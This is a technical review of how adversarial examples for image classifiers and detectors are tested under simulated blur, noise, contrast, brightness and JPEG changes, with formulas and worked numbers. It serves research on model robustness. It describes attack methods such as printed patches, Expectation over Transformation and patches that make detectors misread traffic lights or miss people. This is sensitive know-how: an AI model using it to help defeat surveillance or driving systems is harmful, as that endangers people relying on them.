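# Testing adversarial examples with synthetic blur, noise and contrast changes in place of real-world conditions

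## Adversarial examples and the reasons for testing them under simulated conditions

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output while people still see the original content. The best-known examples are photographs. An image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, might correctly label a photo of a washing machine, then give a different label after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that a person hardly notices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes this as an evasion attack, which targets a finished model in use, and distinguishes it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. Researchers demonstrated evasion attacks on spam filters as early as 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could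 compute the harmful change effectively for neural networks by following the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker pushes the model towards an error.

A perturbation budget, ε, limits how much each pixel may change. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then |x′ − x| ≤ ε must hold for every pixel in every colour channel, measured here in grey levels from 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a pixel value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses an ε of 16 or less in most of its experiments because people take such changes for slight noise, if they notice them at all. The size of the change explains little of its effect, since much larger random noise causes far fewer errors. Noise raises or lowers pixel values at random, while the attacker chooses the direction for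 each one. The attack therefore depends on a fine pattern, which a little blur or a poor print might ruin.

Some attacks do not keep to a perturbation budget. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that covers one area and makes a model misclassify the object or scene it is placed on. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a standard classifier labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, the classifier labelled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker also works in scenes its makers never saw, so an attacker can print it once and reuse it elsewhere.

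### From the file to the model's input

An attacker who targets a spam filter or malware detector submits a file and knows that the model will receive exactly those bytes. Robots, surveillance systems and phone apps get their images from a camera, so the attacker controls only an object in the world and not how it is captured or processed. An attack that reaches the model through a camera or other sensor is a physical attack. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference with a formula. If x is the original image and δ is the attacker's pattern, a digital attack gives the model x + δ, while a physical attack gives it x + P(D(δ)), where D turns the digital pattern into a physical object and P turns that object back into pixels. Both steps lose information. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150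 papers, adds that a physical pattern has to be stronger than a digital one for the sensor to pick it up, and that it may still lose its effect before it reaches the model.

Printing is the first step that alters an adversarial example, because no printer reproduces every colour a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scanned colours with the originals. The median colour difference was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable, and average colour intensity fell by 46%. The scanner may have caused some of that loss. Lighting then scales the print's colour values up or down, tints them and may add glare.

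An adversarial pattern loses detail when it is photographed from a distance. Shrestha and colleagues designed a vehicle-roof decal, two metres wide and 256 pattern elements across, for aerial images in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The decal is about 36 pixels wide in such an image, so each pixel averages roughly seven pattern elements in each direction, and the detail in individual elements is lost. Viewing angle also compresses the pattern. A flat patch seen from 60 degrees off the perpendicular appears half as wide.

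A camera's lens slightly blurs each point of light, more so when out of focus, and its sensor adds random noise, which is more noticeable in dim light. The camera's processor then turns the raw measurements into a colour image by filling in missing colour values, removing noise, sharpening and adjusting tones. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) showed that this processing, which attack research had long treated as harmless, can destroy, introduce or amplify adversarial patterns. The paper's patterns fooled a classifier 92% of the time when the images came through one particular camera processor, and were designed not to affect the same classifier when they came through others. A result from one camera may therefore not hold for another, even with an identical model.

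Finally, a person or program crops the object out of the photograph, straightens it and resizes it to the model's input dimensions. Each resampling mixes neighbouring pixels again.

A synthetic transformation T is a change made to an image in software to simulate the effect of one of these links. Researchers apply T to the adversarial image x′ and feed the result, T(x′), to the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) matches several transformations to real conditions: Gaussian noise to low light, defocus blur to an out-of-focus lens, and brightness to the time of day. The table extends this list to the whole chain.

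| Link | Effect on the pattern | Usual synthetic stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Colours shift and dull | Colour remapping, contrast change |
| Lighting | Values rise, fall or flatten | Brightness and contrast change |
| Distance | Fine detail averages out | Downscaling, Gaussian blur |
| Viewing angle | Pattern narrows and skews | Perspective warp |
| Lens and camera movement | Points spread or smear | Defocus blur, motion blur |
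| Sensor | Random variation appears | Gaussian or shot noise |
| Processing and storage | Sharpening, denoising, compression | JPEG compression |
| Cropping and resizing | Neighbouring pixels mix | Rescaling, small shifts |

Kurakin and colleagues argued that printing, photographing and cropping an image amounts to a combination of much simpler changes, so testing those changes one at a time helps to explain their combined effect. This is reasonable, but in a real photograph the changes happen in a fixed order, and the order affects the result. A lens blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise, so software that adds noise first and then blurs the image smooths away noise that a real photograph would have kept. JPEG compression is also an incomplete substitute for a camera's processing, because it covers storage but leaves out most of what Phan and colleagues found to matter.

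### Whether blur breaks the model, and whether the attack survives blur

Two quite different experiments both involve putting blurred images into a classifier, and readers often mistake one for the other.

Tests of common-corruption robustness involve no attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ordinary photographs and measured how often classifiers still labeled them correctly. They define corruption robustness as the average probability that f(c(x)) = y, where f is the classifier, x is the image, y is its true label, and each corruption c is weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. They define adversarial robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer that any change within a small size limit can cause. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation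 Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

This kind of test combines the two. It starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and an adversarial version that it misclassifies, then applies T to the adversarial version to see whether the model still gets it wrong. The attacker chose the adversarial input to be as harmful as possible, while T is an everyday disturbance not chosen for its effect on the model. If the model now gives the right answer, the transformation has destroyed the attack.

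The strength of T does not depend on ε. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls blur, noise and similar changes safe perturbations because they do not change the true label, however much they alter the pixels. An attack with ε = 8 changes no pixel by more than 8 grey levels, whereas a strong contrast change may shift most pixels by 40 and still leave the image easy for a person to recognise.

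A report that an attack "survived" heavy blur can mistake errors caused by the blur for errors caused by the attack. Suppose a model misreads 70 of 100 adversarial images after blurring, but also misreads 60 of the 100 unattacked originals after the same blur. Most of the 70 errors would probably have happened without the attack, so the experiment has mainly measured how much blur reduces the model's accuracy. The unattacked image under the same transformation is called the clean control, and a survival figure is hard to interpret without one.

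### Why researchers simulate

In a physical test, someone has to print the adversarial example, place it in a scene and photograph it, then repeat the process for every setting. Software can apply nine strengths of blur to a thousand images in a morning. Lian and colleagues used a driving simulator instead of real streets to run more than 8,000 evaluations covering 23 attacks and 48 object detectors (models that locate and name objects in a scene). Running that many evaluations with printed stickers and parked cars would be impractical.

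Physical tests are expensive, so they tend to be small. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) write that the samples in the field's physical experiments are so small that "typically one cannot draw statistical conclusions", and that the experiments serve as proof that an attack can work at all. Their benchmark, *REAP*, renders digital patches onto photographs of 14,651 real road signs. To check the rendering, they also photographed real signs with and without a patch, but managed only 44 pairs.

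The decal study by Shrestha and colleagues had too few photographs to show whether the attack fails in the real world. They stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. The attack never succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of altitudes, compared with a success rate of 12.1% in simulation. For zero successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for n = 21 is 13.3%, just above the simulated figure. An attack with a true success rate of 12.1% would fail 21 times in a row in about one such experiment out of fifteen. The photographs also came from only seven camera poses, and if each pose counts as a single trial, the limit rises to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues correctly conclude that their test cannot distinguish an attack that fails in the real world from one that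 works at the simulated rate, and estimate that doing so would take on the order of 100 usable pairs at fixed geometry.

Their session also shows how hard it is to keep conditions constant. Somebody reassembled the printed frame of position markers incorrectly, so the team had to calculate each camera distance afterwards from the known length of the model car. The two vehicles also covered different ranges of altitude, so the effect of altitude could not be fully separated from the effect of the vehicle. In software, a researcher can change only the blur, so any change in the model's answer is due to the blur.

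The same lack of control makes it hard to compare results between papers. Teams photograph at different times of day and use different printers, cameras, angles and distances. Hingun and colleagues consider the resulting success rates not directly comparable, and Lian and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to capture identical outdoor conditions twice. By contrast, anyone can rerun a Gaussian blur of a stated width on a stated set of images and should get the same result.

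Safety is another reason to test under simulated conditions. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, point out that repeating a driving test along many camera paths is often unsafe. This is plausible for any experiment meant to make a car misread a stop sign.

For these reasons, digital testing remains common even for new kinds of model. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that studies of how lighting affects vision-language models, which take images and text together, have generally been done digitally.

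### The price of control

Every T relies on guesses about the form and strength of a real effect, and the simulation alone cannot show that a guess is wrong. Hingun and colleagues note that earlier digital tests of patches assumed that the patch is square, that it lines up with the edges of the image, that the attacker can put it anywhere, and that light and pose do not vary. None of these assumptions holds for a sticker on a road sign. The researchers found that success in simple simulations was a poor predictor of success on their more realistic benchmark.

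Yuan and Zhang compare the available methods and find a weakness in each. Benchmarks of real photographs offer little control over the view, since each picture records one pose, one distance and one kind of light. Simulators allow that control, but their scenes don't correspond to any real place. Flat transformations of an image are also controllable, but they reproduce the behavior of a real patch poorly. They are least accurate at close range and steep angles, where they can predict a high success rate for a patch that almost never works in physical tests. Phan and colleagues found that a camera's processing can also amplify a pattern, and when it does, a test that omits the processing underestimates the attack.

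A simulated test also needs some photographs to check whether the model responds to T(x′) roughly as it does to a photograph of the real object. There can be far fewer photographs than simulated images. Without them, the result holds only for the transformation, and we can only conjecture that it applies to real-world conditions.

### Testing an example and building one

Attackers also use the same transformations to make adversarial examples more robust. Brown and colleagues computed their toaster patch by repeatedly pasting it into different images at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusting it to work well on average over all of them. This is a variant of Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a method that optimises an adversarial example for its average success over randomly drawn transformations. A researcher testing a finished example varies T to see when the attack stops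 working, whereas EOT changes the example itself until it can withstand the choices of T that the attacker included.

Anyone judging a claim based on such a test should check whether the adversarial examples were designed to withstand the test conditions. Kurakin and colleagues did not prepare their images for the camera, so they describe the success rate they measured as a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could achieve. The same applies to blur, noise and compression. If a company reports that mild blur removes nine attacks in ten, but all the attacks came from a method that took no account of blur, the figure does not measure how the system would fare against an attacker who expected blur.

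## What blur, noise, contrast change and compression do to an adversarial image

An adversarial image x′ is the original image x plus the attacker's perturbation δ. Blur and JPEG compression mostly defeat an attack by removing parts of δ. Noise leaves δ in place but moves the whole image to a nearby point where the model may classify it differently. Brightness and contrast changes have little of either effect. Kurakin and colleagues tested all five but gave no formulas, so the formulas below are the common ones, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

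### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A neighbour u pixels across and v pixels down gets the weight

G(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

where σ, in pixels, sets the width of the blur. Testers use it to imitate an out-of-focus lens, ink spreading on paper, or the loss of detail with distance.

Blur is linear, so blurring x + δ gives the same result as blurring x and δ separately and adding them. This lets us follow δ on its own. Any pattern is a sum of waves, each with a frequency f in cycles per pixel. A wave with f = 0.25 repeats every four pixels, and one with f = 0.05 repeats every twenty. Gaussian blur multiplies the height of each wave by exp(−2π²σ²f²).

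A blur with σ = 1 weakens fine perturbations much more than coarse ones. For a wave that rises and falls by 16 grey levels at f = 0.25, the exponent is −2π² × 0.0625, or about −1.23, so the blur multiplies the wave by 0.29 and leaves 4.7 levels. At f = 0.05 the factor is 0.95 and 15.2 levels remain. If the wave alternates from one pixel to the next, it drops below half a grey level, and rounding can then erase it.

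Blur tends to remove a much larger share of a fine perturbation than of the photograph, because it mainly removes high frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that natural images are concentrated at low frequencies, while perturbations computed against a normally trained network are spread fairly evenly over all frequencies.

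How much blur improves accuracy depends on the model under attack. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed everything above a cut-off frequency from adversarial images, then raised the cut-off step by step. For convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local filters, accuracy rose to a peak of around 40% as the picture became recognisable, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the attack returned. At low frequencies, these networks classified adversarial and clean images equally well. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, did 10 to 20 percentage points worse on adversarial images than on clean ones even when only low frequencies remained. A blur that corrects a convolutional network's answer may therefore not correct a transformer's.

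Those main experiments used images 32 pixels wide, where fine and coarse perturbations differ little. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) makes this point about the same dataset, and found that defences for larger images were about as vulnerable to coarse perturbations as undefended models. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the frequencies involved in attacks vary with the dataset. It calls the belief that attacks must be fine-grained a fallacy, and traces it to the early success of blur and JPEG as defences. Attacks on newer systems don't have to be fine-grained either. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted attacks on vision-language models to low or to high frequencies, with ε = 8, and both kinds worked.

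Some attackers avoid coarse patterns, mainly because people notice them. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that low-frequency perturbations are easy to see even when they are small. An attacker who uses a sticker doesn't have to worry about this. *BlurNet* (2019) compared the frequency spectra of a plain stop sign and one carrying a physical attack and found no significant visible difference, so blurring the input is a doubtful defense against that kind of attack.

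### JPEG encoding

JPEG also discards fine detail, but it works by rounding, so it treats strong and weak perturbations differently. The encoder separates brightness from colour, usually halves the colour resolution, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns and rounds every weight c to a multiple of a step size Q:

c′ = Q × round(c / Q)

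The steps are generally larger for finer patterns and grow as the quality setting falls. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step Q is 12 for the coarsest diagonal pattern and 99 for the finest.

Suppose δ adds a diagonal wave with an amplitude of 8 grey levels to a block, which JPEG represents as a weight of 32. If the wave has the finest pattern and the photograph has almost nothing at that frequency, 32/99 = 0.32 rounds to zero and the wave disappears. If it has the coarsest diagonal pattern, rounding can change the weight by at most 6, or 1.5 grey levels, so most of the wave survives.

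At quality 75, the step for the finest pattern is 50, and 32/50 = 0.64 rounds up to one full step. After decompression, the wave is 12.5 levels high, stronger than the attacker made it. A wave 6 levels high would have vanished at the same setting. Blur weakens every wave at a given frequency by the same factor, whatever its height, but JPEG has a threshold, so a result obtained with ε = 4 is weak evidence about ε = 16.

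An attacker can place a perturbation in frequencies that JPEG keeps. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a perturbation meant to protect personal photos from misuse in deepfakes. Its energy lies in the low and middle frequencies, and its structure remained after compression at quality 75 and 50.

As a stand-in, JPEG covers only storage and recompression, not the rest of the camera's processing.

### Contrast and brightness

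The usual contrast change moves each pixel towards or away from a middle value m, which may be 128 or the average of the image:

T(x′) = α(x′ − m) + m

Substituting x + δ for x′ gives the original image with its contrast scaled by α, plus αδ. At α = 0.5, a 16-level perturbation shrinks to 8 levels, but the contrast across every edge in the photograph also halves, so the ratio between them stays the same.

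Clipping and rounding are the exceptions. With α = 1.5 and m = 128, a pixel of 220 becomes 266, and the same pixel with 16 added becomes 290. Both are clipped to 255, which removes the perturbation at that pixel. With α = 0.2, a 2-level perturbation shrinks to 0.4 of a level. Rounding then removes it at about six pixels in ten and increases it to a full level at the rest, so the pattern becomes uneven.

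A brightness change adds a constant to every pixel, T(x′) = x′ + β, and leaves the perturbation δ unchanged except where pixels clip at 0 or 255. This agrees with the low destruction rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured for brightness and contrast changes.

A contrast change may reduce the model's accuracy much more than it weakens the attack. In tests without any attack, Yin and colleagues found that a standard ImageNet classifier correctly classified 76% of unaltered photographs, 70% after brightness changes and 44% after contrast changes, averaged over five strengths of each change. The control that applies the same change to unattacked images therefore matters most when testing contrast.

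Testers use the contrast formula for haze or flat light and the brightness formula for a lighter or darker scene. Both formulas apply the same change to the whole frame, and they leave out shadows, glare, coloured light, and any light that falls differently on a printed patch than on its surroundings.

### Why noise can undo an attack that it leaves in place

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel and colour channel:

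T(x′) = x′ + n, with each value of n drawn from N(0, σ²)

For noise, σ is the standard deviation in grey levels, not the width of a blur. Adding noise leaves the perturbation intact, since x′ + n = x + δ + n, and chance cancels very little of it. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In that space, a perturbation of ±8 levels in every value has a length of about 3,100. Noise with σ = 8 has about the same length, but its direction is random, so its typical component along the perturbation's direction is only 8, enough to offset about a quarter of one percent of the perturbation.

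Noise can still change a model's answer on an adversarial image, because such an image often lies just beyond the decision boundary, in a region the attacker had to search for. The decision boundary is the surface where the model switches from one label to another. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that this boundary lies far from an ordinary image in most random directions, so only very strong noise makes a classifier misread one.

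If the boundary were flat, noise would push x′ towards the true class as often as away from it, and fewer than half of the noisy copies would recover. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found a much higher recovery rate in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. They tuned their attacks to stay as close as possible to the original images, and noise of the right strength raised accuracy on small images from zero to about 85%, compared with 94% on clean images. A flat boundary cannot explain this, so curvature must be helping.

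A short calculation shows how. Let g be the model's score for the true class minus its score for the wrong one, so that g is negative at x′. Close to x′,

g(x′ + n) ≈ g(x′) + n·∇g + ½ nᵀHn

where ∇g is the slope and H is the matrix of curvatures. Averaged over many draws of noise, the slope term disappears, since n points uphill as often as downhill. The curvature term leaves ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. With 150,000 directions, even slight curvatures can add up to a steady drift.

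Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that adding noise to adversarial images tended to move the scores back towards the true class, while the scores of clean images moved in no particular direction. A detector based on this effect caught 99% of attacks on small images with under 1% false alarms. They suggest that common attacks overfit to the exact pixels of one image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the boundary between a test image and its adversarial version curves more than the boundary between two test images. In normally trained networks, it also tends to bend away from the clean image. This is consistent with the adversarial example lying in the tip of a bulge, with the true class on most sides.

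The effect of noise also depends on how far the attack pushes the image past the decision boundary. Roth and colleagues say that plain noise usually can't restore the right answer without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. This seems to contradict Dziedzic and Krishnan, but their attacks stopped just past the boundary. Their paper also reports that larger perturbations make the right answer harder to recover, so mild noise is unlikely to undo them.

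Their experiments also complicate the frequency explanation of blur and JPEG. Noise, coarser colour steps and frequency-based compression restored about the same share of labels, and each worked best at about the same distance from the input image. For an attack that barely succeeds, the size of the disturbance mattered more than its type. Blur also moves the image away from the input, so it may undo such an attack even when the formula shows that most of δ remains.

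### How real lenses blur

An out-of-focus point of light looks more like a disc than a Gaussian, which no camera lens produces exactly. The disc has sharper edges. For a disc of radius r, a Gaussian with σ = r/2 has the same spread. The table shows what remains of a wave 16 levels high after each blur, with σ = 1 and r = 2.

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | After Gaussian blur | After disc blur |
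|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.10 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | −2.1 |

Disc and Gaussian blur have nearly the same effect on coarse waves. At f = 0.25 the disc removes more of the wave than the Gaussian does. Beyond about f = 0.3 the disc swaps the wave's light and dark stripes, which a Gaussian never does, so this part of the perturbation pushes pixels in the opposite direction from the one the attacker chose. A Gaussian is therefore good enough for testing coarse attacks, but it can overstate or understate the effect of disc blur on fine ones.

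Real lenses also produce blur that isn't disc-shaped. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) built a benchmark, OpticsBench, from lens faults such as coma, which gives points of light a comet-like tail, and astigmatism, which stretches them. They computed the blur shapes from wave optics, separately for red, green and blue, and matched each in size to a disc. They tested about 70 classifiers on ImageNet photographs blurred this way. They found that accuracy and the ranking of the models both varied strongly with the shape of the blur, and concluded that disc-shaped blur is only a weak proxy for these faults.

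That result shows that two blurs of equal size can affect the same model differently, which is reason enough to distrust a survival figure based on a single blur shape. But it comes from clean images and compares computed blur with a disc-shaped blur, so it can't be used to estimate how many attacks a real lens would destroy. The stronger blurs were also larger than an entire image would normally suffer, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, though a distant pedestrian a few dozen pixels high might be blurred that much.

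*Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2026) compared Gaussian blur with simulated lens blur by training a network to sharpen out-of-focus photographs. Trained on blur computed from 420 lens designs, the network scored 24.74 decibels on real photographs, where a higher score means a result closer to the sharp original. It scored 22.34 when trained on Gaussian blur of matching size, and left much of the real blur behind. This study didn't test an attack either. Real blur differs from uniform blur partly because it varies with depth, so a lens focused on a stop sign blurs the trees behind it but not the sign.

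### Sensor noise and exposure

The formula for Gaussian noise uses one strength for the whole image. A sensor produces noise from two main sources, which *MSSIDD* (2024) describes. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of light particles and grows with the light. Read noise comes from the electronics and does not depend on it. *Beyond Image Prior* (2024) combines them in a Gaussian whose variance depends on the signal, which amounts to

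variance = a·s + b

where s is the amount of light a pixel receives, and a and b depend on the sensor and its settings. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons varies by about 100 from shot noise, or 1%. One that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. A printed pattern that changes the reflected light by 5% therefore stands well clear of the noise in sunlight and sinks into it in deep shade.

This formula applies to the raw sensor values. Cameras then brighten dark tones with a tone curve, typically by raising the light value to the power 1/2.2. The curve makes shot noise almost equally strong at every brightness, so constant Gaussian noise is a fair substitute in well-lit areas. In shadow, the curve amplifies read noise, so constant Gaussian noise is too weak there. Denoising and colour reconstruction then mix neighbouring pixels, which makes the remaining noise blotchy rather than independent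 at each pixel.

Exposure also acts before the tone curve. Doubling the light multiplies the final pixel values by 2^(1/2.2), or 1.37. A pixel of 100 becomes 137, and a neighbour that the attacker raised to 116 becomes 159, so the difference between them grows from 16 to 22. Adding β = 37 in software brightens the first pixel by the same amount but leaves the difference at 16. A change of exposure is therefore closer to contrast scaling around black than to the usual brightness formula. Real tone curves also flatten near white, which shrinks the perturbation there.

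On a real camera, every setting that changes brightness also changes something else in the image. A longer shutter time adds motion blur, a wider aperture reduces the range in focus, and a higher ISO setting, which amplifies the signal, makes noise more visible. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of a screen taken with a real camera at varying settings, and reports that existing digital augmentations do not cover the resulting changes. A successor dataset contains photographs of prints, which is closer to a test of printed attacks. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the controlled part of both datasets uses 27 combinations of ISO, shutter time and aperture. The shutter times alone range from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, a 250-fold difference in light.

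*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores under synthetic corruptions with their scores on photographs from real adverse conditions. The scores correlated very strongly, and the paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. That may well be right for ranking models by their average performance. But scores can correlate strongly across models even if each synthetic corruption is wrong in detail, as long as good models handle both kinds of corruption well. Those details still matter for an adversarial image, because they determine whether its fine pattern survives.

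### The order of the steps

In a camera, light passes through the lens to the sensor, the processor turns the sensor's signal into an image, and compression comes last. According to *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), the processor typically corrects sensor offsets and faulty pixels, then reconstructs full colour, reduces noise, adjusts white balance and corrects colour. Tone adjustment and sharpening normally follow.

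Software that blurs after adding noise loses most of the noise: with σ = 10, a one-pixel Gaussian blur leaves about 2.8.

Contrast is a more important example because it seems harmless on its own. Halving the contrast of a finished noisy image shrinks the picture, the perturbation and the noise together. Halving the light in the scene shrinks the picture and the perturbation before the sensor adds its noise. The ratio of perturbation to picture is the same in both cases, but the ratio of perturbation to noise is lower in the dim scene. A test that applies contrast and noise only one at a time will miss this and overestimate how well the attack works in dim light.

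A test should also apply blur before the tone curve. Where black and white stripes blur together completely, averaging the pixel values gives 128, while averaging the light and then applying the tone curve gives 186, a much paler grey. The error from averaging pixel values is small for a faint perturbation, where pixels of 104 and 136 average to 120 instead of 121, but it is too large to ignore for a patch in saturated colours.

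Lee and colleagues follow the physical order in their simulation, and leaving out the camera's noise and processing lowered their score from 24.74 to 23.49 decibels. A simplified version of the sequence for an adversarial image is:

1. Divide the pixel values by 255 and raise them to the power 2.2, which approximately undoes the tone curve.
2. Multiply by the change in light.
3. Blur with the chosen lens shape.
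4. Add noise with variance a·s + b and clip to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Reapply the tone curve, with denoising and sharpening if the camera uses them.
6. Convert to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and encode as JPEG.
7. Decode, crop and resize to the model's input.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, found that cropping and rescaling also made attacks less effective, which they attributed to the change in the perturbation's position and scale. A test of blur alone should therefore keep the crop fixed.

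### Pixel scale, clipping and resizing

Some software stores pixel values from 0 to 255 and some from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 8 on the first scale has σ = 0.031 on the second. Applying σ = 8 to an image on the 0 to 1 scale hides the picture, while applying σ = 0.031 on the 0 to 255 scale has almost no effect and makes every attack appear to survive. Many classifiers also subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation before they process an image, which creates a third scale. It is safest to apply every transformation before that step and to look at a few of the results.

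Clipping errors are harder to spot. In 8-bit arithmetic, 250 + 10 can wrap around to 4, which turns near-white pixels almost black. If the program uses floating-point values and never clips them, the model receives values that a standard 8-bit image file cannot store, and bright areas keep a perturbation that saturation would have removed in a real camera.

The usual mistake with blur is to leave out the image size. When an image is resized, σ shrinks in proportion to the width, so a blur of σ = 1 on a photograph 1,000 pixels wide becomes a blur of σ = 0.25 at 250 pixels. At f = 0.25 on the small image, the 16-level wave from the first example then keeps 14.8 levels, compared with 4.7 if a blur of σ = 1 is applied after resizing. Müller and colleagues resized their images first to avoid weakening the effect. A real lens blurs before any resizing, so a test that imitates one can blur at either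 size, as long as the tester converts σ and reports the width at which it applies.

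## Choosing the transformations' ranges and steps

A parameter grid is the set of strengths at which a tester applies each transformation, such as Gaussian blur with σ = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 pixels. An attack that survives σ = 0.5 but fails at σ = 1 looks robust on a grid that stops at 0.5 and harmless on one that starts at 1. A survival figure therefore means little without its grid, and the tester should have a reason for both ends of each range. Testers can base their ranges on earlier papers, the strengths at which people can still recognise the image, the conditions a system has to work in, or measurements of a printer and camera.

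### Ranges copied from earlier papers

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, trained a patch that stops a detector from finding the objects in a scene. During training they multiplied the brightness by random factors between 0.4 and 1.6, rotated the patch by up to 10° and tilted it by up to 5°. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, used the same factors and angles to train patches that make a detector read a red traffic light as green. On a 0–255 scale, a factor of 0.4 turns white into a grey of 102, and a factor of 1.6 turns everything above 159 white. They used this range to train the patch, not to test it, so it does not establish the range over which the patch worked. In their road trials, the patch never made the detector read red as green under a bright, clear sky.

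Another set of numbers has spread in the same way. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) rotated its patches by up to 20° each way, because a printed patch may hang slightly askew. *DAP* (2023), which hides people from detectors, and *Vision Transformers* (2025) both use ±20° too, with the same size range of 25 to 125% and brightness range of ±0.1. Finding identical figures in separate studies suggests that they were chosen more by convention than by measurement.

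A range can also follow from the attack scenario. *APRICOT* (2019), which presents a dataset of photographed patches, assumes that an attacker can't know where the photographer will stand. It therefore optimises its 60 patches for every rotation and for sizes from 5 to 50% of the image.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) has separate tables of EOT ranges for flat images, rendered 3D objects and 3D-printed objects, none of which includes blur. For the printed objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues added wide lighting changes and separate errors for each colour, because colour accuracy varied from print to print. They call the result "a crude approximation" of rendering and photography.

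Two widely used tests of finished images come with little explanation of their transformation strengths. Kurakin and colleagues show theirs only on the axes of their plots and give no reason for them. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose five severities per corruption for their benchmark, ImageNet-C, and describe them as running "from negligible to pulverizing". The exact values are in the code. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of that code with separate values for three image sizes.

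The table converts brightness and noise to grey levels and gives ImageNet-C's values for large images.

| Source | Purpose | Brightness and contrast | Noise (σ) | Blur and JPEG | Angle and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-C | Testing models | Brightness +26, +51, +77, +102, +128; contrast × 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 20, 31, 46, 66, 97 | Gaussian σ 1, 2, 3, 4, 6; disc radius 3, 4, 6, 8, 10; JPEG quality 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | Elastic distortion |
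| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | Building attacks | ±13 | 0 to 26 | None | ±22.5°; size × 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Athalye and colleagues, rendered objects | Building attacks | Background only | None | None | Any rotation; distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 3D-printed objects | Building attacks | ±38 and × 0.5 to 2.0; each colour ±38 and × 0.7 to 1.3 | 0 to 26 | None | Any rotation; distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
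| Pavlitska and colleagues | Building attacks | × 0.4 to 1.6 | None | None | Turn ±10°; tilt ±5° |
| *Vision Transformers* | Building attacks | ±26; contrast × 0.8 to 1.2 | 26 | None | ±20°; size × 0.25 to 1.25 |

ImageNet-C's values are poorly suited to testing adversarial images because even the mildest are strong. Its first noise setting, σ = 20, is larger than a perturbation budget of 16. Its first contrast setting removes 60% of the contrast, and its first JPEG setting is quality 25, far below what cameras normally use. These steps make sense for measuring how models degrade, which was Hendrycks and Dietterich's aim, but an attack may stop working at a setting milder than the first.

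The benchmark only raises brightness and lowers contrast, so it has no simple darkening to represent shade or a dull print. To brighten a pixel, the code raises the largest of its three colour values and scales the other two to match, instead of the usual method of adding the same constant to all three. In a pixel whose largest value is 100, adding 26 raises all three by about a quarter, and the adversarial perturbation grows with them.

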